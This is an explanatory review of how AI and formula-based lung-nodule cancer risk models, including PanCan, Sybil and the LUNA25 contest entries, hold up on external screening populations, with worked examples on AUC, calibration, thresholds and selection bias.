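Radiation dose matters too, because low-dose scans are noisier. In *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification Using Radiomics*, Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on standard-dose scans from LIDC-IDRI and tested them on low-dose scans from the same collection. The AUC was 0.789 and the sensitivity was only 57%. When they first used a neural network to make the training scans look like low-dose ones, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.861 and a sensitivity of 74%.

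The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is weaker than it appears. The test half of the low-dose scans had about 35 nodules labelled malignant, so the gain amounts to roughly six nodules, and the labels were radiologists' ratings rather than diagnoses. The network that altered the training scans had also learned how low-dose scans look from all of them, including the test scans, though without their labels. A hospital that tried the same method on new scans might gain less.

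Screening populations also differ in smoking history, which affects how many people have cancer and what kind. Granulomas, small lumps of inflamed or scarred tissue left by old infections such as tuberculosis, can resemble tumours and are much more common in some countries than in others. How people came to have a scan also matters. *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules* notes that the earliest risk formulas were based on clinic patients, who already had a high chance of cancer and whose nodules were mostly larger and solid.

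Even within one screening programme, the first round differs from later ones. A nodule on a first scan may have been there for decades, whereas one that is new a year later has grown recently. AuntMinnie's *CT lung screening risk models optimize nodule management* quotes a commentary by Marjolein Heuvelmans and Matthijs Oudkerk on a comparison of several risk formulas. All of the formulas did much worse on nodules that appeared after the first round. The UKLS formula's AUC in that comparison was only 0.58.

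### Which small nodules the radiologists wrote down

Screening programs also differ, less obviously, in their rules for recording nodules. The PanCan formula had an AUC above 0.90 in its first external test, on nodules from British Columbia, but 0.834 in its second, on nodules from the Danish trial. Van Riel and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the rules for marking nodules, the share of cancers and the people screened.

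The Canadian records included nodules of 1 or 2 mm, while the Danish radiologists recorded nothing below 3 mm. Nodules that small are hardly ever cancer, and a formula that relies on size gives them very low scores. Suppose its AUC is 0.834 on a set with 1,000 benign nodules of 3 mm or more. Now add 700 tiny benign nodules that all score lower than every cancer. The AUC becomes

(1,000 × 0.834 + 700 × 1) / 1,700 = 0.90.

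The extra 0.07 comes entirely from cases that need no judgment, and the formula performs no better on any nodule that would worry a doctor.

The recording rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When researchers recalculated the formula's weights from the Danish data, its AUC rose from 0.834 to 0.870, but part of that rise came from fitting and testing the weights on the same nodules. The weight for sex also changed direction. Being a woman multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.82 in the Canadian data and by 0.49 in the Danish data. Only 66 Danish participants had cancer, so the reversal could be due to chance, though the Canadian weight might be too.

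Which nodules meet a size limit also depends on who measures them. *Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images* selected NLST scans with a solid nodule that a commercial program measured at 5 mm or more. In 15% of these scans, the longest diameter in the trial's own records was 4 mm. Two archives with the same size limit can therefore differ in which nodules they include.

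### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

In a new population, a model can get worse at ranking people by risk, which lowers the AUC. Its calibration, the match between its scores and the real risk, can also get worse while the AUC stays the same, and calibration affects how many people score above a fixed threshold.

Suppose software estimates each person's cancer risk, and screening programmes recall anyone who scores above 5%. The scores are well calibrated in programme A. Programme B screens 10,000 people with the same mix of disease, but its scanners produce sharper images, and every score comes out twice as high.

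| People | Cancers among them | Score in programme A | Score in programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 6% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The order of the scores is the same in both programmes, so the AUC is 0.89 in both. But programme A recalls 1,000 people and finds 80 of the 118 cancers in the first round of recalls, while programme B recalls 2,000 and finds 110. Programme B's results aren't simply worse, but they come from a different operating point that nobody chose. If the scores in programme B had instead been half those in A, none would exceed 5% and the software would miss all 118 cancers, with the AUC still at 0.89.

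Programme B can fix this by halving the scores or by raising the threshold to 10%. Both work because the ranking is intact. If the ranking has deteriorated, no new threshold will restore the original combination of sensitivity and specificity.

Calibration can also fail when the images are the same and cancer is simply rarer. If nothing else differs between the two populations, there is an exact correction for the odds, which are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

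new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer in the new population / odds of cancer in the training data).

About 7.8% of the 16,077 NLST nodules that several groups used for training were malignant, compared with 2.3% of the nodules from three European trials that one of these groups used for testing. If the populations differed only in this rate, a score that correctly meant a 20% risk in the NLST would mean a risk of about 7% in the European trials. The populations also differ in other ways, so researchers have to compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.

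Doctors act on these percentages. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of Australia's national programme, reports that British guidelines and British Columbia's screening programme use PanCan's probabilities. The Australian programme uses them only for first scans because the formula doesn't account for growth. *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation* describes a commercial program, trained on the NLST and cleared in the United States, that scores nodules from 1 to 10. Under one proposed scheme, a score of 4 or less means a risk below 5%, and a score of 9 or more means a risk above 65%. If such a program is badly calibrated at a hospital, these risk estimates will be wrong there, and doctors can't tell from the program's output unless the developers have added a separate measure of uncertainty.

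Formulas that select people for screening can have the same problem. *Improving Lung Cancer Screening Selection* tested five of them on a general population in the northern Netherlands and found that all five overestimated the risk of cancer to some degree.

A programme can spot part of this problem early, because it can see within weeks what share of people score above the threshold. But it can't tell from that share whether more people have cancer or the scores have merely shifted. To distinguish the two, it needs enough diagnoses, which at about one cancer per 100 people takes thousands of scans and at least a year of follow-up.

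### An American-trained network on three European trials

In *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk* (2025), Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues report one of the largest external tests of a nodule network. They trained the network on the NLST and tested it on first-round scans from the Danish trial, MILD and NELSON, which included 7,794 nodules, 180 of them malignant, from 4,146 people. An earlier network from the same research group had done about as well as radiologists when tested only on Danish nodules, so MILD and NELSON are the more demanding part of the test.

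The comparison was with the PanCan formula. The table gives the AUC for all nodules, for those of 5 to 15 mm, and for distinguishing the 180 cancers from 360 benign nodules of similar size.

| Nodules | Cancers counted | Network | PanCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All | Diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
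| 5 to 15 mm | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Size-matched | Diagnosed at any time during screening | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The network's ranking of nodules clearly held up in the move from America to Europe. However, its AUC of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because PanCan, a formula that depends mostly on nodule size, reached it too. Among all nodules, the network was significantly better than PanCan only for cancers within two years (P = .02). Its advantage is in mid-sized nodules, where all three differences were significant, and above all in the size-matched set. The third and last rows of the table use the same 180 cancers, so the fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.79 comes entirely from comparing them with different benign nodules.

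PanCan's 0.60 in the size-matched set is also well below its 0.706 in van Riel and colleagues' set. Antonissen and colleagues may have matched the sizes more closely, which would make their set harder for every model. This network's 0.79 therefore does not show that it is worse than its predecessor, which had 0.86 on size-matched Danish nodules.

For nodules of 5 to 15 mm, Antonissen and colleagues used the highest threshold at which each method still caught every cancer diagnosed within a year. At those thresholds, the network classed 68.1% of benign cases as low risk and PanCan classed 47.4%. The network would raise 319 false alarms per 1,000 benign cases, 39% fewer than PanCan's 526.

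They could find that threshold only because they knew which nodules were cancers. It sits just below the lowest-scoring cancer in this test, and the next programme may have a cancer that scores lower. If a threshold just catches all n cancers in a test, it will miss on average one in n + 1 cancers of the same kind on new scans. There were 129 cancers of 5 to 15 mm, and only some of them were diagnosed within a year, so the expected loss is at least one in 130 even if the population stays the same. The comparison between the two methods is fair because both used hindsight, but 68.1% is an optimistic forecast for a threshold fixed in advance. "Low risk" also covers only the first year, so a nodule in that group could still be diagnosed as cancer later.

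RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) shows three nodules for which the network estimated cancer risk better than PanCan did. The network gave a 6.8 mm cancer a risk of 15.9%, compared with 1.2% from PanCan, and a 9.7 mm cancer a risk of 32.3%, compared with 3.2%. It gave a 19 mm benign nodule a risk of 4.7%, compared with 32.7% from PanCan. The researchers picked these cases to show the network's strengths, so the examples can't be used to judge how often it does better. No radiologists read the scans. Noa Antonissen, who led the study, told RSNA that the network needs prospective testing before clinics can rely on it. Siemens Healthineers, which makes CT scanners, was one of the study's two funders.

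### How much training data a network needs

More scans would fix a model's weakness in new populations if the cause were too few training examples. To test how much the number of examples matters, Bogdan Obreja and colleagues at the same Dutch centre trained a network on all 16,077 NLST nodules and again on smaller portions, then tested each version on the Danish trial. RSNA reports that training on 80% of the nodules gave the same performance as training on all of them. With 20%, about 3,200 nodules, the network was still nearly as good as 11 clinicians.

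The clinicians' scores may again be those from van Riel and colleagues' study. If so, this result adds no new evidence about how well clinicians perform.

The smaller portions also came from the NLST's 33 centres and its variety of scanners. The experiment reduced the number of examples much more than their diversity, so it doesn't show that 3,200 nodules from one hospital would be enough. Obreja and Colin Jacobs, the senior author, similarly recommend spending money on scans from other populations and scanners, and on rare types such as nodules with cysts or nodules in the airways, rather than on more examples of common types.

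Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University who wrote a commentary on the study, cautioned that the results hold for this model and may not apply to others. She also thinks the network reached the lowest error rate that the noise in the data allows. That limit can only apply to the information the network received. On size-matched Danish nodules, a network that also received an earlier scan did better than one that received only the current scan, which suggests that adding a new kind of information can help even when adding more nodules doesn't.

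### Sybil in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea

Sybil has had more external tests than most models. It estimates a person's risk of lung cancer for each of the next six years from a single low-dose scan, without marked nodules or clinical data. Peter Mikhael and colleagues trained it on the NLST, and their paper *Sybil* reports tests on held-out NLST scans and at hospitals in Boston and Taiwan. Other researchers have since tested it in South Korea (Lee, Chae and colleagues, *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, 2025) and Chicago (Behrman, *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, 2025).

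| Test | Size | AUC for cancer within one year | Six-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held-out scans | 6,282 scans | 0.92 | 0.75 (concordance) |
| Boston | 8,821 scans | 0.86 | 0.81 (concordance) |
| Taiwan | 12,280 scans | 0.94 | 0.80 (concordance) |
| South Korea | 18,057 people | 0.91 | 0.74 (AUC) |
| Chicago | 2,092 scans | 0.94 | 0.79 (AUC) |

The concordance index resembles an AUC but takes timing into account. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person diagnosed earlier had the higher score. A six-year concordance index is therefore not directly comparable with a six-year AUC.

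Sybil's AUC for cancers within a year does not fall consistently outside the NLST. It is 0.06 lower in Boston, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce, and slightly higher at the Taiwanese hospital and in Chicago. A higher AUC doesn't mean that Sybil works better at a site, since the mix of people there may be easier to sort by risk. The Taiwanese hospital, for example, also scanned people who had never smoked.

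Sybil's results are weaker for later years. In Chicago, its AUC fell from 0.94 for the first year to 0.90, 0.86, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.79 for successively longer periods. This is probably because most cancers diagnosed within months are already visible on the scan, whereas to predict a diagnosis five years later, Sybil may have to estimate risk from lungs without a tumour.

Lee and colleagues separated these tasks in people aged 50 to 80 who had a scan at a Korean check-up centre. Of these people, 92 (0.5%) were diagnosed with lung cancer within six years.

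| Smoking history | People | Cancers | AUC, cancer visible on the scan | AUC, future cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 pack-years | 2,848 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Never or light | 9,943 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Sybil ranked visible cancers well in both groups. For future cancers in people who had smoked little or not at all, its AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?* (Hall, 2025) reports that Lee and colleagues think this may be because Sybil was trained on heavy smokers. Lung cancers in never-smokers more often start as hazy or partly hazy nodules, and their biology is different. The training explanation is plausible, but each AUC is based on a few dozen cancers at most, and cancer may also be inherently harder to predict in someone whose lungs show no damage from smoking. To decide between the explanations,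 someone would have to train a model on never-smokers and see whether it does better.

The Chicago test addressed race. Of its participants, 62% were Black, whereas earlier American tests had used groups that were more than 90% white. Behrman reports that the results stayed strong among Black participants alone. There were 68 cancers in total, and some participants had hardly any follow-up, so the results for later years are uncertain. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* tested 6,127 people in one health system to see whether Sybil performed worse for women, because most of its training scans came from men. The one-year AUC was 0.89 for both sexes, and the six-year AUC was higher for women (0.87) than for men (0.79; P = .01).

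Sybil did much worse with hospital patients who had persistent nodules. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports an AUC of 0.666 for cancer within a year. Many of these patients had scans with contrast dye, which was absent from Sybil's training scans, but the AUC was still only 0.678 among the 121 patients without it. The choice of patients is a more likely cause. Every patient had a nodule that hadn't gone away, so the study lacked the easy cases that raise the AUC in a screening population, much as a size-matched test does. Sybil's risk estimates were also poorly calibrated, too low for low-risk nodules and too high for high-risk ones.

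CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction* describes Sybil as still a research tool, with two prospective trials planned. One will include people whose nodules were found on scans done for other reasons.

### Twice as many positive scans in Brazil

A Brazilian screening trial shows the effect a fixed threshold can have in practice. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, dos Santos, Teles and colleagues (2025) used a program to find and measure nodules on 779 scans from 2013 and 2014 and assign each scan a Lung-RADS category. Two thoracic radiologists, who hadn't seen the program's output, agreed on a category for each scan. Categories 3 and 4 counted as positive.

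| | Software negative | Software positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists negative | 496 | 136 | 632 |
| Radiologists positive | 11 | 136 | 147 |
| Total | 507 | 272 | 779 |

The radiologists called 19% of the scans positive and the software 35%. Nine participants had lung cancer, and the radiologists and the software both called all nine positive, so the software's 136 extra positive scans included none of the cancers diagnosed in the trial. One in 16 of the radiologists' positive scans came from someone with cancer, compared with one in 30 of the software's.

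Dos Santos and colleagues could compare their results with an earlier test of the program on LUNA16, whose scans come from American centres. They write that differences in image quality, scan settings and the frequency of granulomatous disease may have affected the Brazilian results. In one case, the software assigned category 4B, while the radiologists recorded a significant finding other than suspected cancer. The person had tuberculosis and improved with treatment.

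The study can't show how much of the excess comes from the move to Brazil. Measuring that would require the same program to categorize American scans under the same rules, and it might classify too many of those as positive too. Measurement errors may also contribute. The program badly outlined 11% of the nodules it found, mainly solid ones next to the lung's outer lining, and a wrong outline can push a nodule over a size limit.

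Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the software could sort scans by urgency, with the apparently negative ones last. Their results include one scan that the radiologists rated 4B and the software rated category 1, although they write that the software missed no scan in the radiologists' category 4. That lesion hadn't changed a year later. The software caught all nine cancers, but this is weak evidence of high sensitivity, since a program that misses one cancer in five would still catch all nine about 13% of the time.

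### The same detectors on American, Portuguese and Chinese scans

*Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) compares two detection systems across countries. One is a widely used network trained on LUNA16, and the other, Tri-Reader, combines several networks trained on LUNA16, LUNA25, scans from Duke University and simulated scans. The table shows average sensitivity over seven settings, from one false mark in eight scans to eight false marks per scan.

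| Test set | LUNA16 network | Tri-Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, public test scans | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Duke, private test scans | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Portugal | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| China | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Both systems did best on the Chinese scans, the farthest from their training data, and Tri-Reader's sensitivity was 0.26 higher there than on the Portuguese scans. Nationality probably has little to do with this difference. The Chinese set has one labelled nodule per scan and focuses on indeterminate nodules, many of them malignant. In the Portuguese set, several radiologists marked nodules, and those that Tri-Reader missed averaged 4.1 mm, compared with 6.5 mm for those it found. Its confidence was also higher for nodules marked by all three readers than for those marked by only one.

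As with PanCan, the rule for what counts as a nodule strongly affects the score, and Tushar and Lo deliberately kept each set's own rule. Their results show realistically how much published sensitivities vary, but they can't separate the effect of new patients and scanners from that of new labels. At one false mark per scan, the LUNA16 network found between 52% and 66% of the nodules in these four sets, well below the 96.9% reached by the best combined program in the LUNA16 contest. Part of that difference must come from the 1,104 doubtful nodules that the contest left out.

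### One training archive for most models

Almost all AI models for predicting lung cancer were trained at least partly on NLST scans, according to *Performance of lung cancer prediction models* (2025). This is understandable because the archive is large, has reliable diagnoses and is open to researchers, but relying on it so heavily weakens the evidence in several ways.

Developers can no longer compare these models fairly on the NLST. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker* left Sybil and a network by Venkadesh and colleagues out of its NLST test because both had trained on that trial. The overlap isn't always obvious from a data set's name. *Auditing Sybil* notes that LUNA25's public collection of 4,069 scans is a selection from the NLST, so it isn't an external test for Sybil. The Kaggle scans aren't either. The vision-language model had an AUC of 0.895 on held-out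 NLST cases, 0.763 on a public set of 70 cases and 0.768 on 51 never-smokers. The two outside sets are small and about half of their cases are cancers, but the drop is large enough to show why testing on a held-out part of the same archive isn't sufficient.

Models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. If three of them classify a nodule as benign, that is less reassuring than the same conclusion from three independent readers, because the shared training data may lack examples of a rare cancer.

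External archives also become less independent as tests when they are reused. Researchers have tested PanCan, several networks from the Dutch group and Obreja's reduced versions on scans from the Danish trial. People designing new models know which earlier designs did well on those scans, so the scans gradually become part of development, even if no network trains on them. Google's second test set, from an American academic centre, avoided this problem but had only 27 cancers.

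One proposed remedy is transfer learning, in which developers take a model trained on a large archive and train it further on a smaller set of local scans. In a commentary reported by RSNA, the researchers Shao and Niu recommend it for hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the archive. The adapted model is a new model, so the hospital needs further local cases with known outcomes to test it.

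AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a systematic review by Rezaeianzadeh, Leung and colleagues, who found 91 new risk models published between January 2020 and January 2026. Of these, 56 select people for screening and 35 estimate whether a nodule is malignant. Fewer than half of the 91 had a robust external test. An earlier version of the review, *Risk prediction for lung cancer screening*, covered 68 models up to 2024 and found the same.

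Where studies reported both internal and external AUCs, the external ones were generally lower. Researchers checked calibration far less often than ranking. Of the 35 nodule models, 14 had a calibration check on data from the original population and only five had one on outside data. For the other 30, there is no published evidence that a predicted risk of 10% matches the actual risk in another population. Rezaeianzadeh and colleagues considered none of the 91 models ready for clinical use, and they would prefer that researchers test and update tools clinics already have, such as PanCan and Lung-RADS, rather than build more.

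## Sixty-five radiologists against the best algorithm on indeterminate nodules

In 2025, researchers at Radboudumc ran LUNA25, a contest centred on an external test. Teams trained algorithms on NLST nodules, the organisers tested them on nodules from three European trials, and radiologists read 300 of the same nodules. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.78, while 65 radiologists averaged 0.70. The organisers published their rules and protocol before the final test, so readers can check the study against each of the five premises.

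### The training and test nodules

The public training collection, *The LUNA25 Challenge*, has 4,069 scans from 2,120 people. Peeters and colleagues describe them as baseline scans, but there are nearly two per person, so many probably come from later screening rounds.

| | Training | Final test | Part the radiologists read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | NLST | Danish trial, MILD, NELSON | Danish trial, MILD, NELSON |
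| Malignant nodules | 555 | 156 | 100 |
| Benign nodules | 5,608 | 312 | 200 |
| Share malignant | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Nodule size | Not limited to 5 to 15 mm | 5 to 15 mm | 5 to 15 mm |

The training nodules varied widely in size. *NodMAISI* (2025), which reuses most of the collection, gives a mean of 12.7 mm and a standard deviation of 6.8 mm. An algorithm could therefore learn that larger nodules are more likely to be cancerous, but this helped very little in the final test because the organisers had matched the benign nodules to the cancers by size.

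The organisers had first planned an easier test, with 65 malignant and 818 benign nodules of all sizes from the Danish trial, according to ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, abstracts from the European Society of Radiology's congress in March 2025. Their own algorithm had an AUC of 0.91 on that trial. The PanCan formula had already reached 0.90 on a Danish set with the same numbers of cancers and benign nodules, so this test would have left little room to show that one algorithm was better than another.

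Modest AUCs are expected when nodules are matched by size. The winning algorithm's AUC of 0.78 is close to the 0.79 that Antonissen and colleagues' network achieved on size-matched nodules from the same three trials. The two networks were tested on different sets of nodules, so these figures don't show which is better, but they give no sign that the contest greatly improved accuracy.

The LUNA25 labels appear sound. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a later benchmark that includes Danish nodules similar to some of those in the LUNA25 test. According to UNICORN's *T2*, pathologists had confirmed the cancers among these nodules, and the benign ones came from people without lung cancer who had at least two years of negative follow-up scans. If LUNA25 used the same rule, a few slow-growing cancers could still be labelled benign. Such errors would lower the scores of the software and the radiologists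 alike, unless one of them was better at recognising slow-growing cancers.

The test nodules were all solid or part-solid, according to ESR's *Research Presentation Session* from the 2026 congress, where the organisers presented their results. The result therefore doesn't extend to purely hazy nodules.

### How teams submitted their algorithms

Contestants never received the test scans. LUNA25's *Rules* required each team to pack its algorithm into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers ran the containers on their own platform, without internet access and with a limit of five minutes per case. For each case, the algorithm received a CT scan and the coordinates of one nodule, and returned a risk score between 0 and 100.

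LUNA25's *Phases* describes the contest's two stages. During four months of development, a team could submit up to 15 times and see its score on a hidden "tuning cohort" on a public leaderboard. In July 2025, each team could submit one algorithm for the final test. Teams could therefore adapt their algorithms to the tuning cohort but not to the test nodules. The contest ranked teams only by AUC, according to LUNA25's *Task for AI*, so calibrating scores well or choosing a good threshold did not improve a team's rank.

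The leaderboard predicted the final result poorly. Park and Jung's *Explainable Multi-Scale Multiple Instance Learning for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.9366 on the tuning cohort, far above the winner's 0.78 on the nodules the radiologists read. The tuning nodules were probably easier, perhaps because they varied in size like the training nodules. Fifteen attempts can also inflate a score, but hardly by that much.

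Grand Challenge's *Autumn Newsletter 2025* (2025) lists the top three teams as Thomas Buddenkotte, Vaicebine and MClab. The MClab team, from the University of Seoul, explains its method in the slides *Nodule Classification using a Multi-Task Training* (So, Cho and colleagues, 2025). They started with a network trained to recognise actions in video clips, since a stack of CT slices has much the same format as a series of video frames. They then trained it to classify a nodule and trace its outline at the same time, on the theory that the shape helps with the diagnosis. The final score combined the results of three copies of the network, each trained from a different random start.

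Their slides also show why a hidden test is useful. The slides list 4,069 patients in the training data, but that is the number of scans. If a team splits such data by nodule without keeping each person's scans together, the same nodule can appear in the training set and, a year older, in the validation set, which will make the validation score too high. Such an error could mislead the team, but it couldn't raise the team's score on a hidden set of European nodules.

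The funders included MeVis Medical Solutions and Siemens Healthineers, which both sell medical imaging products. LUNA25's organisers also promised the five best teams a place in the consortium named on the paper, so the winner's developers had a stake in how the paper presented their system. The hidden test set limits how much these interests could affect the scores, and members of the organising institutions could not win or appear in the final ranking.

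### What the radiologists had to do

Each of the 65 radiologists assessed the same 300 nodules, for a total of 19,500 assessments. The organisers had picked the nodules at random from the final test set. The radiologists worked between June and September 2025 and agreed not to discuss cases with other readers or with developers of lung software.

Besides the scan, the radiologists received the person's age and sex and the nodule's volume and diameter. They gave two answers for each nodule. One was a malignancy score from 0 to 100 in steps of 1. The other was a risk class, which LUNA25 defined by what should happen next:

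- Low risk means that the person returns to regular screening.
- Intermediate risk means a follow-up scan after a short interval.
- High risk means immediate action, such as a PET/CT scan or referral to a lung specialist.

This arrangement avoids two problems of the Google study. The radiologists could express fine differences in suspicion, so Lung-RADS categories didn't lower their AUC. They had no earlier screening scans for comparison, but they wouldn't have had any in practice either, because all the test scans came from the first screening round.

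The study still left out how much each person had smoked, which a screening programme usually has on file, and whether a parent or sibling had lung cancer, which it may have. It is unclear how much this information would have helped, because everyone in these trials had a substantial smoking history, and the PanCan formula, which takes family history into account, did badly on size-matched nodules.

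### The difference in AUC

Of the 20,000 possible pairs of a malignant and a benign nodule, the algorithm ranked about 15,600 correctly and the average radiologist about 14,000.

| Reader | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.78 (0.73 to 0.84) |
| 65 radiologists, average | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74) |

The P value for the difference was .001, which corresponds to a confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.13. Most of that uncertainty comes from the nodules, because all 65 radiologists read the same 100 cancers.

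In their protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, the organisers predicted only that the best software would be non-inferior to the average radiologist. Moving to superiority afterwards is not a problem here because the whole interval lies above zero. The software would therefore pass the non-inferiority test with any margin, so the choice of margin could not have affected the verdict.

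LUNA25's website lists 75 radiologists who finished all 300 cases. The results presented at the 2026 congress include all 75 and give an average AUC of 0.69, while Peeters and colleagues analysed 65 and found an average of 0.70. Neither abstract explains why ten readers were left out. Based on the two averages, those ten had a mean AUC of about 0.63, although rounding allows anything from 0.56 to just under 0.70. Leaving them out therefore raised the radiologists' average slightly, if at all, and does not change the conclusion.

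The radiologists' scores varied a good deal. Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026) reports that the algorithm outscored 62 of the 65. If the individual AUCs followed a bell curve around 0.70, three at 0.78 or above would imply a standard deviation of about 0.05, with around one radiologist in six below 0.65 and one in six above 0.75. Part of that spread is chance, so some of the three who matched or beat the algorithm might not do so on another 300 nodules.

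The 65 radiologists came from 23 countries. Those listed on the website work at university hospitals, smaller hospitals and private practices, mostly in Europe, and only one works in the United States. Because of this variety, their average represents European radiologists who volunteer for such a study reasonably well. It is a weaker guide to a programme in which a few specialists read thousands of screening scans a year.

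Radiologists have scored higher on similar nodules. The eleven readers in van Riel and colleagues' study averaged 0.819 on size-matched Danish nodules, 0.12 above the radiologists in LUNA25. Their test was probably easier, because it included cancers above 15 mm and scans from later rounds, on which some cancers had had more time to develop visible signs. But the gap between these two groups of readers is larger than the gap between the software and the radiologists in LUNA25.

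### One reader's opinion or several

The figure of 0.70 is the average of 65 separate AUCs. It isn't the AUC that the radiologists would reach by combining their opinions, which could be considerably higher. Take two readers who score two cancers and two benign nodules:

| Nodule | Reader A | Reader B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Cancer 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Benign 1 | 60 | 10 | 35 |
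| Benign 2 | 10 | 60 | 35 |

Each reader ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75, and so does the "average reader". The averaged scores rank all four pairs correctly and have an AUC of 1. Real readers gain less from averaging because they tend to make mistakes on the same nodules.

Developers routinely use this effect. The MClab team combined three networks, and Park and Jung combined seven. Some screening programmes also combine human readers, as the UKLS pilot did by using two per scan. LUNA25 compared the software with radiologists working alone. That is the right comparison for a programme where one radiologist reads each scan, but it probably exaggerates the software's advantage over two radiologists.

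### Twelve per cent more cancers or 20% fewer false alarms

To compare decisions as well as rankings, Peeters and colleagues counted a nodule as positive if a radiologist rated it intermediate or high risk, which let them calculate the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity. The algorithm has no such classes, so its threshold can be set anywhere. Two natural choices are a threshold that matches the radiologists' specificity, where any advantage for the algorithm appears as extra cancers found, and a higher one that matches their sensitivity, where the advantage appears as fewer false positives.

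Peeters and colleagues found that the algorithm correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules than the radiologists at the first threshold and produced 20% fewer false positives at the second. The table applies these results to an invented sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 45% for the radiologists.

| | Cancers called positive (of 100) | Benign nodules called positive (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
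| Average radiologist | 75 | 110 |
| Algorithm at the same specificity | 87 | 110 |
| Algorithm at the same sensitivity | 75 | 70 |

The table treats each percentage as a share of all the malignant or all the benign nodules, which fits the two AUCs fairly well. If the percentages are instead relative to the radiologists' own counts, the algorithm would find nine more cancers in this example or raise 22 fewer false alarms.

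The system achieved its two gains at different thresholds. Radboudumc's news item says that it found 12% more cancers "and produced 20% fewer false alarms", as if one threshold gave both. A threshold between the two would give only part of each gain.

Both figures may also overstate the algorithm's performance relative to the radiologists' if Peeters and colleagues matched it to the radiologists' average sensitivity and specificity, because these averages understate the performance of readers who use different thresholds. The AUC comparison doesn't have this problem.

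LUNA25's definitions of the risk classes allowed radiologists either to apply a guideline's size limits or to judge nodules by appearance. A radiologist who strictly applied the volume limits of 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN would call nearly every nodule in the test positive and have a specificity close to zero, while one who judged by appearance would send many of the same people back to regular screening. The radiologists' operating point therefore probably reflects a mixture of guidelines and personal judgment. This makes it hard to know how far the algorithm's advantage at that point would carry over to a programme where everyone follows the same size rules.

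### Picking the winner on the test set

Peeters and colleagues chose the algorithm with the highest AUC on the 468 test nodules and then compared it with the radiologists on 300 of those nodules. This favours the algorithm, which may have come first at least partly because those particular nodules happened to suit it. Any such advantage carries over into the comparison with the radiologists. The radiologists' figure has no matching advantage because it is an average of nearly everyone who took part.

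The size of this bias depends on how many teams were close to the top. With 156 cancers and 312 benign nodules, one algorithm's AUC has a standard error of about 0.025. Much of that error affects all algorithms equally. Suppose the part specific to each algorithm is 0.015 and several teams have equally good algorithms. The winner's AUC will then be too high by about this much on average:

| Equally good teams | Expected excess in the winner's AUC |
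|---|---|
| 5 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.028 |

If one algorithm was clearly better than the rest, the bias is smaller. Even in the last row, the algorithm would still outperform the radiologists by about 0.05, but the lower end of the confidence interval would drop from about 0.03 to almost zero. The P value of .001 probably overstates the evidence if the calculation treated the algorithm as one chosen in advance. The best entry was still probably better than the average radiologist on these nodules, though by less than 0.08.

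The organisers could have removed the bias by choosing the winner on the 168 test nodules that the radiologists did not read, then comparing it with the radiologists on the other 300. The choice of winner would have been less reliable, since only 56 of the 168 nodules were malignant, which is few for telling similar algorithms apart. The organisers could also have tested the winning algorithm, unchanged, on nodules from a fourth trial.

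Comparing the best algorithm with the average radiologist is still reasonable in principle. A hospital can buy the best program available and run it on every scan, but it can't have the best of 65 radiologists read them all. The comparison only requires an unbiased estimate of how good that program is.

LUNA25 now accepts further algorithms for evaluation on the same 468 nodules, under a legal agreement and for a contribution to the costs. The scans stay hidden, but luck will account for more of the top score as more algorithms enter.

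### What a marked nodule leaves out

The radiologists and the algorithms both assessed nodules that had already been located. If detection software used in screening finds 90% of the malignant nodules and the risk score flags 80% of those, together they catch 72%. Radiologists can also miss nodules, so either the radiologists or the software could do better once detection is included.

The task also left out the rest of the scan. A radiologist might see enlarged lymph nodes or a second suspicious nodule and change the patient's plan, but in LUNA25 each answer covered one nodule and was scored against that nodule's label.

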